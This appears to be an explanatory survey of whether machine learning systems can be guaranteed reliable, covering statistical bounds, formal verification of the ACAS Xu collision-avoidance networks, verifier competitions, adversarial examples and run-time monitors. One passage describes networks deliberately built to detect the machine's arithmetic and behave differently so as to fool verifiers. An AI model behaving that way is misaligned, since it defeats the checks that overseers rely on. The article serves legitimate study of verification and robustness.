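# Whether guaranteed reliability is achievable in machine learning systems

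## What a guarantee of reliability would say

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Photo search, machine translation, chatbots and driver assistance all depend on it. Learned systems do well on average, often better than anything people could program by hand, but they occasionally fail in ways that their makers did not foresee. Engineers who build aircraft or reactors want more than good average performance. Before a system goes into service, they want grounds for believing that it will stay within stated limits.

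Researchers disagree about whether a system that learns from data can come with grounds of that kind. Some think that no improvement to present methods, meaning large neural networks trained to fit data or earn reward, will provide them. Others think that such grounds already exist for limited tasks, and still others doubt that anyone needs them. Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "guarantee".

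### How a network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to give one output. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. Designers choose this layout but not the weights. A modern network has millions or billions of weights, and nearly everything it does depends on them.

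Training sets them. Take a network that sorts photographs, and write f_w(x) for its output on photograph x when its weights are w. The developers start with random weights and a collection of m photographs x_i, each with a correct label y_i. A loss function ℓ scores how wrong each output is, and the average over the collection is

L(w) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i).

The gradient of L, written ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size, and repeats this many times. Language models learn by the same procedure, using the next word of a text as the label, so nobody has to annotate the text. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and training shifts the weights towards the actions that earned more reward.

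People can train a network to detect pedestrians without ever stating what a pedestrian is. In ordinary engineering, every component has a written specification, a precise statement of what counts as correct or acceptable behaviour. The US National Academies study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. Writing a better one by hand is hard, since nobody knows how to express "there is a car in this image" as a condition on pixel values. The individual units inside the network don't have even that kind of specification. Training set their weights and nobody assigned any of them a function, so an inspector has nothing to check them against.

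A specification made of examples is always incomplete, because no one can collect every possible input. The examples may also fit a rule that nobody intended. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears. If most of the bears in the training photographs stand in snow, that rule gives a low loss.

### What goes into a guarantee

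A guarantee is a justified statement that, under certain assumptions about the world, a system meets a specification on a stated set of inputs, either always or with a stated maximum chance of failure. A claim of reliability is hard to assess if it omits the specification, the inputs, the maximum chance of failure, or the assumptions.

Suppose a carmaker wants a guarantee for a network that triggers the brakes. The specification might be that the car brakes whenever a person stands in its lane within thirty metres. The inputs covered might be images from motorways in daylight and dry weather, which leaves out night, snow and city streets. The assumptions would include a clean lens and working brakes. The strength could be "always" or "at most one miss in a million such encounters". When critics call a guarantee false, their actual objection is often that one of these four parts is too narrow.

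A guarantee can be sound and still not be very useful. Conformal prediction, for example, lets an image classifier return a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 0.99. The National Academies illustrate it with pictures of a fox squirrel, where each set includes "fox squirrel". But the guarantee covers only whether the set contains the true label, so the classifier may meet it on a hard picture by returning a long list. The guarantee also assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the ones used to calibrate the method.

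A guarantee that allows a stated chance of failure is still a proper guarantee, because safety engineers do not recognise perfect safety. The National Academies define a system as safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates. That level can be very low. A common baseline for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion.

### Proof, bound and record

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer, that a system meets a specification for every input covered. No other kind of support justifies the word "always". A trained network is a fixed formula, so it can be verified in principle, but the computation required is an obstacle in practice. Ugare (2025) notes in *Provably reliable machine learning systems* that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, which means roughly that the time every known method needs can, in bad cases, grow extremely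 fast with the size of the network. The National Academies found that, at the end of 2024, the leading tools competed on small image collections and lagged orders of magnitude behind the vision systems then in use. They judged it infeasible to scale existing methods to provide meaningful safety guarantees for large language models. A proof also needs a specification in mathematical form, which raises again the problem of the car in the image.

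A statistical bound asks for much less. Assume that there is a data distribution, a probability law from which the examples come, and that testers draw n fresh examples from it independently. Let p be the network's true error rate under that law and q the error rate on the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ q + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

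If the network gets 3 per cent of 10,000 test photographs wrong, the margin at 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most about 4.2 per cent. The margin does not depend on the number of weights or the number of possible photographs, so testers do not need to know how the network works internally. For the same reason, a poll of a thousand voters works about as well for a large country as for a city.

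The guarantee holds only if the network is fixed before anyone looks at the test results. If developers try k networks, all settled in advance, and keep the one with the best score, the logarithm becomes ln(k/δ). For a thousand candidates, the margin grows from 1.2 to 2.2 points, which is tolerable. But this correction doesn't apply if they keep adjusting the network in response to its scores, as whole research communities do when they compete on one public test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports critics' charge that researchers end up building models that exploit quirks of the test data, so the scores give a skewed picture of what the models can do.

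If a test of N independent trials produces no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/N at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For a network that reads 3,000 scans without a mistake, the upper limit on the error rate is therefore about one in a thousand, not zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, likewise warns that the absence of recorded side effects does not show that a drug has none.

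The engineers' baseline is a failure rate of one in a billion. By the rule, supporting that rate by testing alone requires three billion independent trials without a failure, which would take 95 years at one trial per second. The best image classifier that the National Academies cite was right 97.0 per cent of the time on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. The National Academies conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

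A track record is weaker support than a bound, though it often looks more impressive. In 2022 commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, which the National Academies translate into taking one flight a day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Those flights were not a random sample from a distribution, because airlines chose the routes, the weather varied, and maintenance crews replaced parts. People find this record persuasive because they also know a great deal about why aeroplanes stay up. For a learned system, the record may be the only evidence, and the formulas above apply to it only to the extent that future cases resemble past ones.

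### When the data changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it encounters in use. The National Academies trace it to three causes. The training data may not cover all the conditions in which people use the system. The data may come from a simulator, because real examples of dangerous situations are scarce. Or the mix of cases may change. Training tends to make a system more accurate on common cases and less accurate on rare ones, and the rare ones may become common in use. The mix changes, for example, when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital is moved to a hospital that treats mostly veterans. The National Academies also report that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners have lost accuracy on other machines, even though the models themselves had not changed.

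Suppose that a system passes N trials without a failure, and that in use one input in a thousand is of a kind that never occurred in testing. The test gives no information about those inputs. In the worst case the system fails on all of them, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3/N to about 3/N + 1/1000. Increasing the number of clean trials from three thousand to three billion only lowers this limit from about two in a thousand to about one in a thousand. The Hoeffding bound rises by the same 1/1000. In practice, nobody knows beforehand what fraction of inputs will be of a kind missing from the tests.

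Developers build detectors for unfamiliar inputs so that a system can refuse to act on them. But a detector is usually a learned component too, and its measured accuracy is a reliable guide only if the unfamiliar inputs used to test it are representative of those it will meet later. The National Academies say no one can test that assumption before deployment. A proof has an advantage here because, if it covers every input in a set, it holds no matter how often each one occurs. But it does not apply to inputs outside the set, or when the world departs from its assumptions.

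### What no program can decide

There are also questions about programs that no general method can answer. The best known is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing's 1936 argument, in its usual modern form, supposes that some program H answers this correctly in every case. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P, uses H to find out whether P stops when it receives its own text as input, and does the opposite. When D is run on its own text, it runs forever if H answers "stops" and stops if H answers "runs forever", so H is wrong about D either way. H therefore cannot exist, and computer scientists call the question undecidable, meaning that no program gives the right yes or no in every case. This rules out a single method that works for all programs,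 but it is still possible to prove that a particular program stops. A network that performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps, for example, always stops. Since a computer stores each input with finitely many digits, checking every input would in principle settle any question about the network's outputs, but it would take too long.

### Can present methods get there?

The clearest case that guaranteed reliability is not achievable comes from software engineering. In *Does current AI represent a dead end*, Eerke Boiten argues that systems based on large neural networks are unmanageable for foundational reasons, and that more work along the same lines will not change this. Boiten is a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University Leicester who spent the first twenty years of his research career on formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to make software meet exact specifications.

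Boiten's argument starts from compositionality, the idea that one can understand a system from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Conventional software depends on it. A team can verify a module once, and everyone who reuses it needs to know only what it does. A trained network, Boiten holds, has no internal structure that relates meaningfully to its function, and every computation involves the whole network. Testers can therefore test only the entire system from outside. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, and one correct answer from a system with some randomness does not show that it will be right again. Testers also cannot tell how much of the system their tests have exercised. Retraining to fix a fault does not confine the change to one place, so new faults are likely and hard to find. He concludes that professionals should keep such systems out of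 any serious application.

Much of the diagnosis has support within the field. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026), of Google DeepMind, observes that it is often unclear whether to attribute a network's behaviour to single neurons, interactions between layers, the training procedure or the data. Researchers are trying to identify the working parts of trained networks, with partial success.

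Boiten's conclusion goes further than his diagnosis supports, though. He calls whole-system testing "a drop in the ocean", which is right if the guarantee must be that the system always works. But testing can support a guarantee with a stated chance of failure, because the margin in Hoeffding's bound depends on the number of tests and not on the number of possible inputs. Random outputs don't prevent this, since testers can count each run as a trial. The lack of separate components is a more serious problem under distribution shift, because a tester who can't see inside the system has only the sample, while an engineer who knows what each component does can reason about conditions that nobody has tried.

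The point about retraining also holds in a weaker form. Testers can rerun the old tests on the new network, but they cannot carry over the confidence they gained from testing the old one. The N in the rule of three therefore goes back to zero with each release, and a company that ships a new version every month will not reach three billion trials of any one version.

Boiten would be happy to be proved wrong. He would like to see compositional neural networks and thinks hybrids with explicit knowledge or theorem proving should be possible. He also accepts current systems as limited-scope components of a larger system if its other parts can reliably catch their errors.

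That last concession is close to the rival view that guarantees are achievable if they are kept narrow. Ugare works on two examples. Incremental verification aims to reduce the work of redoing a proof whenever developers modify a network. Constrained decoding restricts what a language model can output, which can ensure that its code always follows the programming language's grammar, although grammatical code may still do the wrong thing. The National Academies put their hope in the design around the network, such as radar and lidar that still work when the camera fails. If three detectors each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and their failures are independent, all three will miss the same pedestrian only once in a billion. But the failures may not be independent, because fog can impair several sensors at once.

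The remaining view is that measured reliability is enough, as it is for people. Nobody has a proof about a surgeon. Hospitals rely on examinations, supervised practice and results, and Nguyen notes that medicine as a whole achieves reliable outcomes with only a partial understanding of the mechanisms. A learned system can even build up its record faster than a person can, because every copy runs the same weights and the copies' trials add up. (So do their mistakes, since all the copies share the same faults.)

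The comparison is flawed because an examiner knows a good deal about what else a person who passes can do. In a drone race that the National Academies describe, a controller trained by reinforcement learning beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the track changed slightly, the human champions won easily. Results on the old track were a fair guide to how the humans would fly on the new one, but not to how the controller would. Broader training might close the gap, as a defender of measured reliability could reply, but no record from the old track could establish that.

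## An aircraft collision-avoidance network checked by proof

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses measurements of its own aircraft's motion and of another aircraft nearby, the intruder, to produce one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table, computed in advance with a mathematical method for making decisions under uncertainty. The table took up more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table. Together, the networks need less than three megabytes.

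An engineer can in principle read a table entry by entry, but a network also gives outputs for all the points between the entries, and these aren't listed anywhere. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, the rule of three would give only an upper bound on the failure rate of about two in a million, and only for encounters like the simulated ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove properties of the networks instead.

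Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The system chooses among 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers, about 13,000 weights, and five outputs that score the five possible advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

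This network was well suited to a first proof. Its inputs are in feet, radians and feet per second, so a person can write a requirement in one line, which nobody can do for recognizing a car in an image. The network's answers can also be compared with those in the old table.

### What held and what did not

The team wrote ten properties and ran their solver, also called Reluplex, on each.

| Property | Networks | Result |
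|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs |
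| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proof |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | counterexample |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proof |
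| 10. Intruder far away, on a different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof |

Every property has exact ranges. "Distant and much slower", for instance, means that the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and flies at most 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at least 1,145 feet per second.

The counterexample for property 8 exposed a real fault, a disagreement with the lookup table that had also shown up in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples for property 2 led the team to reconsider the property instead. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so they may tell a drone that is already turning to keep turning even though the intruder is far away. The team decided that this was acceptable, which may well be right, but they decided it after seeing the result. Even for a system with five inputs,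 experts did not write ten correct requirements at the first attempt.

### How such a proof works

Each hidden unit in these networks applies the rectified linear unit function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is active when z is positive and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. A verifier searches the stated range of inputs for a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

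Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

and suppose the property is that y is at most 1.5. The cheapest method is to push intervals through the network. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives something between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. That is true but useless here, because 2 is more than 1.5. The intervals have lost the fact that the two units can't both be large at once.

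Splitting into cases gives the true maximum. If the first unit is active, then x₁ ≥ x₂, so x₂ − x₁ is at most 0, the second unit gives 0, and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If the first unit is inactive, the same argument gives y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These are the only cases, so the true maximum is 1 and the property holds. Within each case the network is a linear formula, so linear programming, a standard technique for optimising linear formulas under linear constraints, can find its maximum quickly.

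The best current tools try something in between first. They enclose each ReLU between straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, the line (z + 1)/2 never lies below ReLU(z), so

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the proof succeeds without a split. But the line is too high in the middle, giving 1 at x₁ = x₂, where y is 0. Such gaps add up over many layers, and once they are too large for the verifier to prove the property, it has to split.

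### Why the cases multiply

If n units could each be active or inactive, there are up to 2ⁿ cases to check. The 300 units of an ACAS Xu network give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer. Reluplex checks far fewer because it delays splitting units into their active and inactive cases. It extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming, and treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables that may be temporarily inconsistent. It repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the ranges of other units, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the rest.

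Despite the large saving, checking Property 1 took about 110 hours of computing and more than 1.5 million splits for the 41 networks where the check succeeded. General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. In a test of eight easy questions with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex answered them all in at most 93 seconds each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three, and two of the other four solvers answered none.

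The team also proved that the problem is NP-complete, by showing that a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then a single ReLU can compute

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. Negation is just 1 − x. Add up the results for all n clauses, and the sum can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. (A few extra units take care of inputs that are neither 0 nor 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no method is. This is a statement about the worst case, though. Trained networks are not logic puzzles in disguise,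 and the theorem doesn't tell anyone how hard a particular one will be.

### What verifiers could handle by 2026

In practice, the tools have become much faster. Their developers compete every year, and the organisers run each tool on the same questions and comparable hardware. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three of the next round's thirteen tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds each, giving 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. In 2017, Reluplex had taken more than two and a half hours per network on average to prove property 1, and it could not settle property 7.

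The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months by having an AI system, Claude Code, write the program.

The questions now extend well beyond collision avoidance, to networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, networks that propose settings for a power grid, and the stability of a controller for a small quadrotor. Another set of 1,080 questions covers networks that classify sentences, for example as asking whether the user is talking to a machine. The property to be proved is that rewordings of a sentence stay in the right class. Two tools settled all 1,080, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But the network being checked has only about 4,000 weights. A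 separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof starts from those numbers.

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winner proved all 18 properties of it, each of which allows small changes to some of the pixels, from a single one up to the whole image. The largest open language models have about a trillion weights, some seven thousand times as many. Size isn't even the main obstacle. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, contain multiplications and exponentials that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The two vision transformers in one of the benchmarks have at most 76,000 weights and three layers, and they sort small pictures correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. α,β-CROWN managed 123 of 200 questions about them. (A tool called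 ACT reported proofs for all 200. The benchmark's designers had already removed most of the pictures with a known counterexample, however, so a tool that wrongly answered "holds" would hardly ever have been caught.)

Most of the image questions concern robustness, which means keeping the same correct output when the input changes slightly. A robustness proof covers only the neighbourhood of one picture. In *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, Walker and Lomuscio (2024) looked for a way to turn such local proofs into a statement about the whole data distribution. If the network makes no mistakes in some region, and new inputs fall in that region with probability p, the statistical margin from testing can shrink. With their formula, the margin of 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 test photographs falls to about 1.0 when p is one half. It falls only to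 about 0.87 when p is 1, although the network would then make no errors, so the margin is much larger than it needs to be. They also assume that p is known, but for neighbourhoods of photographs it is unknown and probably tiny.

### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN don't require information about what a network's units do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) asked whether proofs require less computation when this is known. They trained small transformers to find the largest of K numbers and set out to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

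The obvious way to prove a claim about the network is to run it on every input, which gives an exact result. Four whole numbers from 0 to 63 can form 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. But the count rises to 64ᴷ for K numbers, so the method is infeasible for long inputs.

Now suppose that someone has worked out the mechanism. The network gives each number in the sequence an attention score, larger numbers get higher scores, and the output is roughly a copy of whichever number has the most attention. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score. If the largest number beats each of the others by at least g, it receives a share of at least

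1 / (1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵍ),

which for K = 4 and g = 5 is 98 per cent. To find g, a program only has to compare pairs of numbers, of which there are 64², or 4,096. A second check establishes that the network copies each number correctly, even when the remaining 2 per cent of attention goes to the worst possible distractors.

The shorter proof gives a looser limit. The gap in scores between 41 and 42 may be small, in which case the proof has to count every sequence where the network must choose between them as an error, even if the network gets nearly all of them right. Gross and colleagues compared proofs that used different amounts of understanding of the network, and found that more understanding allowed shorter proofs and more faithful explanations gave tighter limits.

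The main obstacle was noise. A trained weight matrix contains a clear pattern plus small irregularities that no explanation accounts for. A proof must hold in the worst case, so it has to assume that the irregularities at every stage combine in the most damaging way. These worst cases compounded even though the network had only one layer and lacked several parts of a normal transformer. The team suggests replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of the typical case, which would not be proofs.

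*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method mainly as a way to grade explanations, and lists two later groups of users, Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. None of this work involves a model close to the frontier, but it is relevant to Boiten's complaint that a trained network has no parts with a meaning. Proofs get shorter when researchers find such parts, but so far they have fully identified them only for toy tasks.

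### When the computer rounds

A proof about real numbers may not hold for a computer, which keeps only a limited number of digits. In standard double precision, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ equals 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 equals 1. Different processors can add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can give different outputs on each.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this in *No Soundness in the Real World* by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic on the machine where they run and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. These networks were designed to deceive, so the result matters most to someone who buys a network from a supplier they don't trust. For an honestly trained network, the danger is smaller and arises when a property only just holds. In the example above,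 y never exceeds 1 and the limit is 1.5, so an error in the seventh decimal place does no harm.

Verifiers also round their calculations. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic and reset its calculations when the accumulated error passed 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues state that this raises confidence but does not guarantee a correct answer. The organisers of the 2026 competition tightened their rules for counterexamples because, under the old tolerances, one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. They admit that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network. One remedy is to include the rounding in the proof, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) aims to do.

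Ordinary bugs are a further risk. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, including one for the winner. In other branches of verification, a small trusted checker goes through the finished proof step by step, so nobody has to trust the large program that found it. The competition does not yet require proofs that such a checker could read, though the organisers name this as a long-term goal.

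### What the proof leaves out

If the verifier is correct and rounding does no harm, Property 3 guarantees that the networks never give "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It applies at distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds the two aircraft meet in less than a second, and a strong turn in that time would move the drone about 22 feet to the side. The property is a sensible minimum, because a network that failed it would be badly broken. But avoiding the collision depends on what the network advised much earlier, and none of the ten properties covers an encounter from beginning to end.

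Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the advisories prevent collisions. They leave that to later work, which would have to combine their proofs with a model of how aircraft move. That model would need assumptions about how quickly the drone responds and what the intruder may do. Using sensor readings adds the assumption that they are accurate. If radar puts the intruder at 5,000 feet when it is at 1,700, the proof remains valid, but the network gives the correct advisory for 5,000 feet instead of 1,700.

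Some verifiers now include the motion in the proof. In one 2026 benchmark, the network being verified contains both the controller and the physics. The control tasks have two to six variables, and three tools settled all twelve questions. The quadrotor benchmark does the same, using a small neural network to approximate the physics. In both, the guarantee depends on how accurate the equations of motion are, so someone has to test them against a real aircraft.

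*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) goes further, arguing that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for such systems. It argues that verifiers can handle only a few neurons or a few varying inputs, and that failures of learned models are too easy to find to expect any given model to be perfect. The paper instead proposes a statistical guarantee, an upper limit on the network's true error rate under the data distribution it meets in operation. IEC 61508, an established industrial safety standard, uses the same measure for the chance that a system fails on demand. Engineers would estimate this limit for the learned component, then use a simulator to work out what it implies for the whole vehicle.

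Their verdict is too harsh for ACAS Xu, where the proofs exist and cover every input in their ranges, though it is fair for a camera system on a city street. But the alternative has the same weaknesses as any bound from testing. It may not hold if the distribution of inputs shifts, and establishing a very low limit on the failure rate takes billions of trials.

### A fallback that takes over

An alternative to proof is run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the network's commands and a basic controller takes over when a command looks dangerous. The standards body ASTM International has had a recommended practice for its use in aircraft since 2017.

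The safety argument relies on R, the set of situations from which the basic controller can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. Before each of the network's commands takes effect, the monitor predicts the situation it would lead to. If that situation is in R, the command goes through; otherwise, the basic controller flies the aircraft. An aircraft that starts in R therefore never leaves it, however bad the network's commands are. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the basic controller, which are ordinary software and small enough for the usual methods.

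ACAS Xu already has a natural fallback in its old table. Designers could keep the part that covers situations where no proof about the networks succeeded and use the networks everywhere else, though this would save less memory than replacing the whole table.

This is probably the most practical answer for controllers, and it fits Boiten's condition that other parts of the system must reliably catch the network's errors. But a cautious monitor interrupts often, and an aircraft that keeps dropping into its fallback mode loses most of the benefit the network was meant to add. The larger difficulty is that the monitor needs accurate information about the situation, which radar or a transponder can provide. If the only evidence of an obstacle comes from a learned vision system, the monitor will repeat that system's mistakes, and a pedestrian whom the camera network misses will be missing from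 R as well.

Regulators have been moving slowly towards rules for learned components. Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that the available standards gave high-level principles but did not specify methods. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in March 2024 for machine learning that assists a human crew or works alongside one, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on more detailed rules. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard for the development process, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The European guidance focuses on how developers choose data, define the conditions of use and test the result, with formal proof as one of several kinds of evidence.

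Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker that wrote a report on formal methods with EASA in 2023, has given the competition three of its networks, which estimate how long a mechanical part will last. One kind of property requires the estimate to stay within a plausible range for given sensor readings. Seven tools settled all 62 questions, with counterexamples for 17 of them.

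## Image classifiers that are accurate but unstable

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, while a network that classifies colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, because each pixel needs three brightness values. Nobody can write a full specification for such an image classifier. Engineers can still ask for robustness to changes too small for a person to see, but most accurate image classifiers lack this robustness.

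Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph made networks give wrong answers. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Random noise of the same size rarely has any effect, so ordinary testing does not reveal the weakness. The altered pictures often caused errors in other networks, including some trained on different data. Later researchers found single patterns that cause a network to make errors when added to many different pictures.

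### Defences and their failures

Many early defences did not last long. Their inventors reported high accuracy against the attacks known at the time, but then somebody designed an attack specifically for each defence. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner studied nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. They defeated six completely and one partly.

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes attack and defence as an arms race and warns that a network trained against one kind of attack may resist only that kind. Researchers now mostly compare defences using AutoAttack, a common test that combines four attacks. The result is only an upper limit on robustness, because a different attack may fool the network on pictures where those four failed.

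The defence that has held up best is adversarial training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the pictures as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average of

max ℓ(f_w(x_i + z), y_i), taken over all changes z no larger than ε,

so the network has to answer correctly on the worst altered version of each picture. No one can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. Developers search for a bad z and train on what they find, which improves robustness but guarantees nothing.

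*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares ordinary classifiers with 186 robust networks from the field's main leaderboard, whose newest entry dates from 2024. In the ImageNet test, an attack may change every brightness value by up to 4/255 of its range. The most robust network classified 62.1 per cent of the pictures correctly under attack and 78.8 per cent of the unaltered ones, while the best ordinary classifier reached 91.0 per cent on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the attack may change values by twice as much. The best robust network scored 75.3 per cent under attack and 93.6 per cent without, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary one. Part of the loss in accuracy comes from the robust networks' older designs, but the robust ImageNet networks still scored 8.5 points lower on average than ordinary networks of the same design.

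### A theorem about networks of fixed size

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, set out to explain why nobody had solved the problem. They take the simplest kind of classification, a function f that gives the label 0 or 1 to every point with d coordinates between 0 and 1, where d is at least 2. Someone fixes the architecture of a ReLU network, meaning the number of layers and the number of units in each, and draws r training examples and s test examples from a data distribution. For infinitely many such functions, and for every ε > 0, there are distributions for which three things are true together, with probability close to 1, once r + s is large enough:

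- Some network of this architecture classifies all the training and test examples correctly.
- Every network of this architecture, including that one, gives wrong answers near at least q of the examples, at a distance of less than ε. The same small change works for all q, and it alters at most two coordinates.
- A network of a different size classifies all the examples correctly, along with every point in a small neighbourhood of each.

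The idea of the proof is simple. Each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, but only x₁ affects the true label. Boundaries at x₁ = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on divide the inputs into stripes, and the true label alternates between 0 and 1 from stripe to stripe. The data set has one point in each stripe, at x₁ = 2/3, 2/5, 2/7, 2/9 and so on. Points with label 0 have x₂ = 0, and points with label 1 have x₂ = δ, a tiny positive number. A network with a single unit can therefore get every data point right by outputting x₂/δ, even though it ignores the stripes that determine the true label.

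Subtracting δ from x₂ at the points with label 1 leaves their true labels unchanged, since only x₁ matters, but it removes the clue and puts all the points on one line. Along that line, the output of a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs has at most 101 straight pieces. Each piece can cross one half only once, while the true labels keep alternating, so the network must misclassify at least 399 of 1,000 points. If it was right on all the original data, every one of these errors is at a point with label 1 and was caused by a shift of δ, which can be arbitrarily small. A network with a few thousand units has enough bends to follow the stripes themselves, so it stays right when x₂ moves.

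More data does not help. The exact condition on the number of examples is

r + s ≥ C · max{ p⁻³, (qP)^(3/2) },

where 1 − p is the probability in the theorem, C is a constant, and P multiplies together the number of units plus one for each hidden layer. For a fixed network, q can therefore grow as the two-thirds power of the amount of data. With eight times as many examples, the theorem guarantees four times as many unstable ones, because more examples bring more stripes and the network has no more bends than before. Adversarial training fails for a different reason. It searches among networks of the same architecture, and since none of them is both accurate and stable, any stability it gains must cost accuracy.

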